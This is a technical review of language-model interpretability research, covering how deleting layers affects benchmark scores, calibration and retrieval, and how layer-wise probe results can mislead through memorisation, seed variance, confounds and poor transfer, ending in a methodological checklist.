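Men and colleagues deleted nine of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and ten of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B. The table shows scores without retraining. The models answer multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, pick the most likely ending of a passage in HellaSwag, and summarize news articles in XSum.

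| Test | 7B, full | 7B, nine layers fewer | 13B, full | 13B, ten layers fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Average of 13 tests | 47.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |

The smaller model kept nearly all of its MMLU score but lost the ability to summarise. Men and colleagues then replaced the deleted layers with small feed-forward networks and retrained the model. This raised the average score to 43.2, but the score on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, rose only to 4.9.

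A model can also keep its MMLU score while becoming much worse at predicting text, the task it was originally trained on. Deleting nine layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B made it process text 19% faster and barely changed its MMLU score, which went from 43.2 to 43.4, but raised its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the model only has to rank the right option above three others.

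The last layer is an exception to the rule that late layers matter less. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its attention part had almost no effect, so most of the increase came from losing the feed-forward part, which Men and colleagues consider part of the model's output step.

Gromov and colleagues deleted layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, then "healed" the models by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on ordinary web text. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat as they deleted more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had deleted 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the first Qwen models. Healing moved this point only slightly, but it helped next-token prediction much more. The loss returned to near its original level and then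 rose slowly with each further deletion.

Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers without measuring anything, sparing only the last one. This performed much worse than choosing layers by angular distance before healing, but the two methods were nearly equal afterward. They conclude that healing mostly repairs the join where the layers used to be, rather than teaching the model new knowledge.

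Llama 2 may have been unusually easy to prune. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed layers from newer models without retraining them, then averaged each model's scores on eight multiple-choice tests. Removing a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, chosen by block influence, cut the average from 0.673 to 0.380, where guessing would score about 0.34. Removing an eighth of Gemma 3 4B's layers cut it from 0.648 to 0.456.

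Sok and colleagues propose a reason why some deep layers can be removed. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant to it. Many heads in deep layers put most of their weight on the marker token at the start of the input, which contains no information about the text. Removing such a head hardly changed MMLU accuracy. Deleting the layers that put the most weight on the marker kept Gemma 3 4B's accuracy at 0.589, well above the result with block influence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method gave 0.390, which was hardly better than block influence and below the 0.426 from deleting layers from the top down.

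The redundant layers are not always the deep ones, however. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* describes two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with the usual placement of normalisation and one with a different design. In both, deleting a layer did more harm the deeper it was, except for the first layer. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that similar layers are close together in some model families and spread across the whole depth in others, so a pruning rule that works for one family may fail for another.

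### Why similarity can misjudge a layer

A layer's small update can have large effects if later layers amplify it. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) calls this a snowball effect. It proves that for any dataset without duplicate inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong when the layer with the lowest cosine score is removed. That score can be arbitrarily close to zero.

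Suppose a layer adds an update of length 0.1 to a vector of length 10, at right angles to it, pointing one way for "yes" and the opposite way for "no". The layer's block influence is only 0.00005, but if a later layer multiplies that direction by 1,000, the answer depends entirely on the update. Other layers can score high by making large changes in directions that have no effect on the output.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist. To see how often real models resemble it, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would mean perfect prediction of the damage. The worst case was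 a middle layer of OLMo, layer 16 in their numbering, which had a very low cosine score. Deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance level on a set of difficult science questions.

They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and that 53.6% of the rankings were substantially wrong. The second figure is more informative because the first comes from a test that requires the exact rank among 28 layers. A random order would fail that test 96.4% of the time, and many of the layers probably do so little that their true order is mostly noise.

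Their alternative scores a layer by the accuracy that the model loses without it:

relevance = 1 − max(A₋ₗ − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

A is the full model's accuracy, A₋ₗ is its accuracy without layer l, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80% to 58% on questions with four options, the layer's relevance is 1 − 33/55 = 0.4. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

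By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task, which cosine scores mostly did not show. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming dataset. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics dataset and reduced it by 6% on the programming dataset.

The table compares methods of choosing what to remove from Llama 3 8B. Each method removed 25% of the model, without healing. The scores are average accuracies on eight tests. For the first column of results, Hinostroza and colleagues pruned the model separately for each test, using that test's training data. For the second, they pruned it once, using a mixture of training data from all eight tests.

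| Selection method | Pruned for each test | Pruned once |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Accuracy after deletion | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Perplexity after deletion | 54.9 | 47.1 |

Measuring the effect of deletion is therefore not enough by itself, since perplexity also measures it, yet choosing layers by perplexity gave worse results than choosing them by cosine similarity. The sample data also matter. With general web text instead of the mixture, the accuracy method's average fell to 50.2, while the average for cosine similarity stayed near 60 whatever the data. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) also finds that the sample data and the objective change which layers look redundant. When the objective was low perplexity, models with better perplexity were often no better at reasoning, and sometimes worse.

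The cosine result here is much better than the one Sok and colleagues report for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Hinostroza and colleagues recalculated the scores after every deletion, which may explain part of the gap. They found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another, so a list of removable layers based on the full model is outdated after the first deletion.

Garcia tried both an interchange test, which swaps two layers, and a replacement test, which copies one layer's weights over another's. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by the replacement test did several times more damage than deleting those chosen by the interchange test. In Llama 3.1 8B, both sets of deletions did equal damage.

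Accuracy-based selection took 4.6 hours on average to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers, compared with nine minutes for cosine similarity. The extra time may not be worth it for anyone who plans to retrain the model afterward. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, retrained models with 25% of their layers removed scored 60.5% with accuracy-based selection and 59.6% with cosine similarity, and removing layers at random was competitive. The choice of method mattered more when 50% of the layers were removed, with scores of 42.2% for accuracy-based selection, 31.2% for cosine similarity and 20.5% for random removal.

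### What the later half of a model does

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) suggests that late layers have a narrower role, refining the prediction of the next token. If they did nothing, deleting them would not harm any task. The paper's main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems.

They compared the length of each layer's update with that of the residual stream. The ratio was steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half had little effect. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's output.

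To separate a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for earlier tokens and measured the change in later ones. Skipping layers in the second half now had almost no effect, except for a few at the top. Evidently, little information from those layers reaches later tokens through attention. Applying the model's output step to intermediate hidden states supported this, as the predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where layers stopped having much effect on later tokens.

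A model can still need layers that look redundant in probing results. If the first half of the model has already computed the relevant facts, a probe for those facts does no better on layers in the second half, but the exact next-token probabilities still depend on those layers.

Models did not seem to use more of their depth for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found that the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the researchers describe the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one, in which each layer performs a smaller step of the computation.

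The researchers had only 20 examples per difficulty level, so they could have missed a modest shift. The result does not seem to be a fixed limit of transformers, since small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for the later steps of a calculation.

### Longer answers suffer sooner

These findings help explain why multiple-choice scores hold up so well after layers are deleted. A rough prediction is often enough to choose among four letters. In a written solution, the model reads each token it produces as input for the next, so one bad token can spoil what follows. If each token had a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, a 300-token solution would have a 74% chance of containing no bad tokens. At 99% per token, that chance would fall to 5%.

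Newer models can lose much more accuracy on tests that require a written answer than on tests with fixed options. When Sok and colleagues disabled an eighth of the attention heads in Qwen3-4B, its average on the eight tests with fixed options fell only from 0.649 to 0.643. Its accuracy fell from 0.861 to 0.317 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, and from 0.750 to 0.543 on a programming test. Gemma 3 12B lost much less on GSM8K, from 0.715 to 0.667, so the size of the gap varies between models.

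*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting even one layer can sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming, and that the depths of the layers responsible differed between Qwen and Mistral. The quality of summaries stayed largely stable, whereas it collapsed when Men and colleagues removed nine layers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that deleting one or two layers can also remove much of the benefit of letting a model reason for longer or try a problem several times.

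The length of the output does not alone explain which tasks suffer when layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues tested a pruned Llama 2 70B on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and accuracy held up about as well as on ordinary MMLU. Accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers, although HellaSwag does not require the model to write anything. They concluded that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that shallow layers are most important for retrieval and for tests scored by probability, and that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation.

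Part of the early decline came from how the layers were chosen. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B, using each task's own training data to choose which layers to delete. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, and the first two deletions lowered GSM8K accuracy only slightly. So reasoning tasks do not need every layer, but they seem to have fewer to spare, and general text is a poor basis for choosing which layers to delete.

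### Attention and feed-forward parts in a search model

Deleting only the attention part or only the feed-forward part of a layer often does less harm than deleting both. In models that generate text, deleting attention parts usually does less harm than deleting feed-forward parts. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shwai He and colleagues in which deleting eight attention parts from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while deleting eight feed-forward parts lowered it to 0.534.

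This pattern reverses in a dense retriever, a search model that turns each query and document into one vector and looks for documents whose vectors are close to the query's. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of E5-Mistral, a 32-layer model already trained for retrieval. They also deleted the same kinds of parts from the original Mistral 7B and then trained it for retrieval. The scores measure the quality of the top ten search results out of 100, averaged over 13 datasets.

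| Deleted parts | Finished retriever | Mistral 7B, trained after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention parts | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 feed-forward parts | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 8 whole layers | 23.8 | 54.5 |
| 16 attention parts | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 feed-forward parts | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 whole layers | 12.9 | 52.6 |

The finished retriever hardly works when half of its attention parts are removed. Its single vector has to represent the whole text, and information from the other tokens can reach that vector only through attention. A model that predicts the next word can often rely on the last few words.

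Removing 16 attention parts hurt the retriever even more than removing 16 whole layers, which make up far more of the model. This is possibly because the remaining feed-forward parts still add updates computed from the wrong inputs. Lei and colleagues chose what to remove by cosine similarity on general web text, so a better choice might have done less damage.

Training after deletion recovered most of the loss. Even the version without 16 attention parts reached 53.7, only 2.4 points below the full model. The near-total failure before this training therefore shows that the finished retriever depended heavily on those parts, but retrieval is possible without them.

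### Speech models inherit their removable layers

Many recent speech recognisers feed sound into a language model. A speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into inputs for the language model. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, asked whether such a system has the same removable layers as the text model inside it.

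Angular distances in Qwen2.5-7B followed nearly identical patterns for written text and speech, with an average difference of about 0.007. Deleting the layers chosen from text gave almost the same error rates as deleting those chosen from speech. Much of this agreement is expected because the standard set-up freezes the language model's weights and trains only the projector. Developers can still use text alone to look for removable layers before building the speech system.

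Moumen and colleagues counted layers as removable if the share of wrongly recognised words rose by no more than a quarter on any test set. After healing, Qwen2.5-7B could lose 28.6% of its layers and Llama 3.1 8B could lose 43.8%. On clear recordings, Qwen's error rate rose from 2.0% to 2.4% and Llama's from 2.7% to 3.3%. Llama 3.2 1B could lose only one of its 16 layers. Healing was essential and had to include the projector. When only the layer after the gap was retrained, Qwen's error rate was 5.9%.

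The same layers could also be removed for speech translation, with different languages and a different encoder. Deleting 32% of Qwen's layers lowered the translation score from 39.0 to 36.1 for French to English and from 27.7 to 25.4 for English to German. Deleting 43% lowered the English-to-German score to 17.1.

One result counts against angular distance as a guide. When Moumen and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model for speech, only 17.9% of its layers could be removed, even though the layers had become more similar, which should have made them easier to remove. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning created dependencies between layers that angular distance does not capture.

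### Confidence changes before accuracy does

A pruned model can keep giving the right answers while its probabilities become less trustworthy. Tropeano and colleagues deleted up to 16 attention parts from five Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models and measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

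ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 75 are right, the calibration error is 0.15. Deleting layers could raise its confidence to 97% without changing any answers. Accuracy would stay at 75%, but the calibration error would grow to 0.22.

Most models lost less than 0.06 in accuracy on most of the eight datasets when up to eight attention parts were removed. Calibration often worsened in Llama and Mistral as more parts were removed, and it sometimes fluctuated much more than accuracy did. But the Qwen3 models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that deletion lowered both the confidence and the accuracy of these models, which brought the two closer together.

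They found a similar mismatch in explanations of the models' answers. A standard method ranks the input words by their importance to the answer. To check the ranking, one removes the top words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. In Llama 2 7B, on yes/no questions about a passage, deleting eight attention parts lowered accuracy only from 0.777 to 0.765, but the average fall in confidence shrank from 0.282 to 0.112. After the deletion, the words that the explanation picked out therefore had much less influence on the answer.

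## When does a probe's score mislead about a layer?

A probe on one layer can outscore a probe on the next for reasons that have little to do with the task. The layer's vectors may make it easier for the probe to memorise words, or may suit the probe's settings better, or the difference may be due to chance. The best layers' scores often differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, so a small error can change which layer scores highest.

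### Memorising words

A probe can tag "dog" correctly by memorising from its training text that the word is a noun, even if the layer does not represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. Their control task randomly assigns each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's scores on the real and random tags.

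They tested both of ELMo's layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the random-tag figures calculated from their results. The untrained layer is a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's embeddings.

| | Linear probe, real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Neural probe, real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
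| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe's accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses a word's identity to help predict its tag.

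Layer 2 leads layer 1 in selectivity only because it scores lower on the random tags, and a layer can lower that score just by losing information about which word it is processing. The lead therefore does not show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Conditional probing halved layer 1's lead over layer 2 but did not reverse it. With the simplest probe on a second task, finding a word's grammatical parent, layer 1 was ahead on both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

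The usual remedy for memorisation is a smaller probe. On layer 1, the neural probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random tags, so most of its extra capacity goes into memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 97.2% and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Using less training data or penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe but mostly did not help.

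### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the strongest probe available, start from the fact that a probe's loss can never be lower than the uncertainty that really remains about the label:

I(h; Y) ≥ H(Y) − average loss of the probe

A probe's estimate of the information in a hidden state is exact only if the probe's probabilities are correct. A better probe therefore gives a closer estimate. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a layer encoding the answer.

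Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. A lookup table with no trained weights is then the best possible solution. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, since people also memorise words when they learn a language.

A control score depends on the layer as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe has a control score of 75.7% on the untrained layer and 65.2% on ELMo's layer 2. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that a control score measures only the probe.

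Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "encodes". For Pimentel and colleagues, a layer encodes a label if any function at all could compute it from the layer's vectors. Hewitt and Liang seem to mean that the vectors have some regularity that lets a probe predict the label without memorising it word by word. Given the data-processing objection, the broader meaning is of little use for comparing layers, but a strong probe can still be used to check a low score.

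### Counting the effort

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how much data it needed to perform that well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together. They imagine two people who have the same hidden states. One of them also knows the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible.

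In the version called the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total number of bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. As with usable information, a label takes fewer bits to encode when the probe assigns it a higher probability.

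Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels and two layers to compare. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Labels sent | Training labels so far | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
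| All | | | 230 | | 340 |

By the last block, the two probes perform equally well, so an ordinary comparison would find no difference. But the probe on layer B needed more examples to reach that performance, and its code is 110 bits longer.

Voita and Titov applied this method to ELMo, using a neural probe with two hidden layers and the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang. Codelength is in thousands of bits.

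| | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more data to learn the random tags, and their code was 75% longer. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 depended on the random seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength than layer 2 with all five seeds.

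Layer 1 therefore scores better on codelength, while layer 2 scores better on selectivity. A layer scores well on codelength if a probe learns the real tags from it quickly, even if knowing the word helps. A layer scores worse on selectivity if words are easy to identify from it. Someone choosing a layer for a tagger would probably prefer codelength, but someone asking whether a layer represents grammar separately from words has reason to look at selectivity too.

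Even codelength doesn't settle some close comparisons between layers. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. For named entities, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 (27 thousand bits) than at layer 2 (30 thousand), but the online code was about the same length at both (27 and 26 thousand).

### Layer 0 and an untrained model

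Besides layer 0, an untrained model of the same shape is a useful baseline. Its random layers still mix information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a probe can learn to use that information.

Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its last column is calculated from their results.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, untrained | Layer 1, trained | Share of the gain over layer 0 that needs no training |
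|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Grammatical relations | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Types of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |

About two-thirds of the trained ELMo layer's gain over layer 0 on parts of speech also appears with random weights, so comparing the trained layer only with layer 0 would overstate the effect of training.

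Probes can also score well above chance on untrained transformers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of one of nine sentences in a prompt and trained a linear probe at the end of the prompt to identify that sentence. In an untrained OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. In the released model, it was right 99.1% of the time.

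Even the shape of a layer-wise curve may have little to do with training. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed models of electrical brain activity. In their own model, a probe for imagined movements had an AUROC of 0.708 at an early stage and 0.507 at the output. An untrained copy had the same early peak, so the peak came from the model's design. A simple classifier using signal strength in five frequency bands scored 0.741, higher than the probe at either stage.

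### Chance and the choice of layer

Probe scores vary with the random seed and the choice of test examples. The layer weights of Niu and colleagues' GridLoc probe, for instance, varied considerably from seed to seed. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on a correlation-based score, and by only 0.0005 in Qwen 2.5 14B. In such cases, reporting a range of good layers makes more sense than naming a single best one.

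To compare two layers, a researcher can count the test examples that only one of their probes gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples, layer 6's probe alone gets 30 right and layer 7's alone gets 20 right. Layer 6 leads by ten examples, or one percentage point. If the layers were equally good, these 50 examples would split between them like coin tosses, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √50, or about seven examples, so a lead of ten could easily be due to chance.

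Choosing the highest-scoring of many layers makes that layer look better than it is. If 32 layers were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.2 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. In practice, all layers share the same test examples, so their errors are similar and the excess is smaller.

Jeon and colleagues measured this effect in 36 combinations of model and dataset by choosing each model's best stage once by its test score and once by its score on separate validation data. Choosing by test score raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36 combinations, it also changed whether the chosen stage scored higher than the model's output. A stage chosen by its test score can never score below the output on that test, so this method is biased in favour of intermediate layers.

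The bias can be small. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* checked its results with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layers using only the training part of each split and scores them on the rest. The original scores were at most 0.010 too high.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on data they do not use for the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation within the training set. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it on validation data, separately for each model, dataset and seed, and then runs the test once.

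A confidence interval reflects only the variation included in its calculation. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) estimates its intervals by resampling three random seeds 200 times. But three seeds can produce only ten different averages for each condition, and resampling them does not show how the result would change with other test examples.

### Cues that come with the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation). Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40. But each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, and the datasets differed in wording, subject matter and number of answer options. The probe could succeed by recognising the dataset, so its score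 does not show that the model separates the three kinds of reasoning at layer 32.

When Sahoo and colleagues removed the linear effects of the dataset, the number of options and the answer length from the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level. But each dataset contained only one kind of reasoning, and each kind appeared in only one dataset, so removing the effects of the dataset was bound to remove the label too. The experiment therefore can't show whether layer 32 also represents the kind of reasoning, and their conclusion that the whole separation came from format is too strong. A better test would include every kind of reasoning in each dataset, or test the probe on datasets it was not trained on.

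The wording of the prompt can also change what a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on plain statements and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy sharply at certain layers when the question was added, so a comparison of layers under one prompt may not hold under another.

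### Tokens, scale and size

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, truth probes on seven Qwen2.5 models did best at 64–80% of the model's depth. With 100,000 labels, probing the best layer instead of the last lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085. With 10,000 labels, a learned weighting of the last few tokens beat the last token alone by 0.025 to 0.046, but with 100 labels the last token was best.

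Vector length also affects a probe's score through the penalty on large weights. If vectors at layer 20 are ten times as long as those at layer 2, a probe on layer 20 can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large. A penalty on squared weights is then a hundred times smaller at layer 20, so the same penalty setting restricts the probe on layer 2 much more. Since vectors in modern decoders tend to get longer with depth, scores can rise with depth even if the information is equally readable at every layer. The remedy is to rescale each number in the vector to mean zero and variance one, using the training data, as Jeon and colleagues did at every stage.

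A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any yes/no labels on 1,000 examples perfectly, so its training accuracy doesn't measure what the layer encodes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, with up to 200 examples, a probe restricted to three directions did better than full logistic regression, but it did worse with 500 or more.

Vector size can also distort comparisons within a layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* found that probes of image models usually worked best inside the feed-forward part, just after its nonlinear step. The vector there generally has more dimensions than the hidden state, and these extra inputs to the probe may explain some of the advantage.

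### When the best layer does not carry over

A probe trained on a layer can do well on data like its training data and fail on new data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were. The table shows the probes' scores for short answers, averaged over three test sets. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers as well as possible, and 0 means no better than chance.

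| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | Last layer | Gemma 2 9B, middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

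In Gemma, probes on the two layers scored almost equally on familiar data, but the middle layer's probe scored 0.24 higher after training on several datasets from a different task. Neither layer's probe transferred well, though. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. New probes could still perform well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of data. The hidden states therefore still encoded the information, but in a different way.

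Sometimes even the ranking of layers does not carry over to data from a new source. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict the language level of learners' essays from nine collections in seven languages. They scored the probes by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance-level agreement. With essays from all nine collections in the training data, the middle layers did best and the average score was 0.587. When they held out one collection at a time for testing, the average fell to 0.379, and the order of models and probes varied irregularly from layer to layer.

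A classifier that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words also scored lower on new collections, falling from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Most of their apparent advantage therefore depended on features of particular collections, such as the topics learners had to write about.

A layer can hold a general representation even if probes trained on it transfer poorly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions, and concluded that there is no universal representation of truth. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of data scored above 0.95 on that kind and in one case only 0.28 on another, while training on all the kinds together produced probes that did well on every kind. Several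 directions may separate true from false statements in one dataset, and that dataset alone is not enough to tell which of them will work elsewhere. Training on varied data makes the probe more likely to find a shared direction if there is one.

### A checklist for a layer-wise study

- Train the same probe on layer 0 and on every layer of an untrained copy of the model.
- Report selectivity or codelength as well as accuracy, and state whether the question is about easily extracted information or all of it.
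- Check how well a classifier can predict the label from the source, length and format of the text.
- Rescale the vectors at each layer, and choose the probe's penalty separately for each layer on validation data.
- Repeat the comparison with another prompt and another way of choosing or averaging tokens.
- Use several seeds, and compare layers on the same test examples.
- Choose the layer on validation data and score it once on the test data. If several layers are within the margin of error, report them all.
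- Test the probe on at least one dataset that played no part in training it or choosing the layer.

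## Does the model use the information where the probe finds it?

A probe can read information from a layer with perfect accuracy even if that information has no effect on the model's output. Suppose one number in a hidden state is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, and the weights that every later layer and the output step apply to that number are all zero. The number stays in the residual stream, so a probe can read the tense from this layer and every later one with 100% accuracy, but changing the 1 to −1 would not change any word of the output.

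Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Deleting a whole layer can't isolate that information, because it removes everything the layer adds. The methods below change a single property or a single vector.

### Encoding a property that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that cannot help with their task. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the task included only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was therefore the same in every example and could not help the models choose an answer.

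They then trained a small neural probe to tell past from present tense using the model's sentence vectors. For comparison, they probed a model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table shows the probes' accuracy for one of their models, a recurrent network. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Pairs in which the property never varies |
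|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

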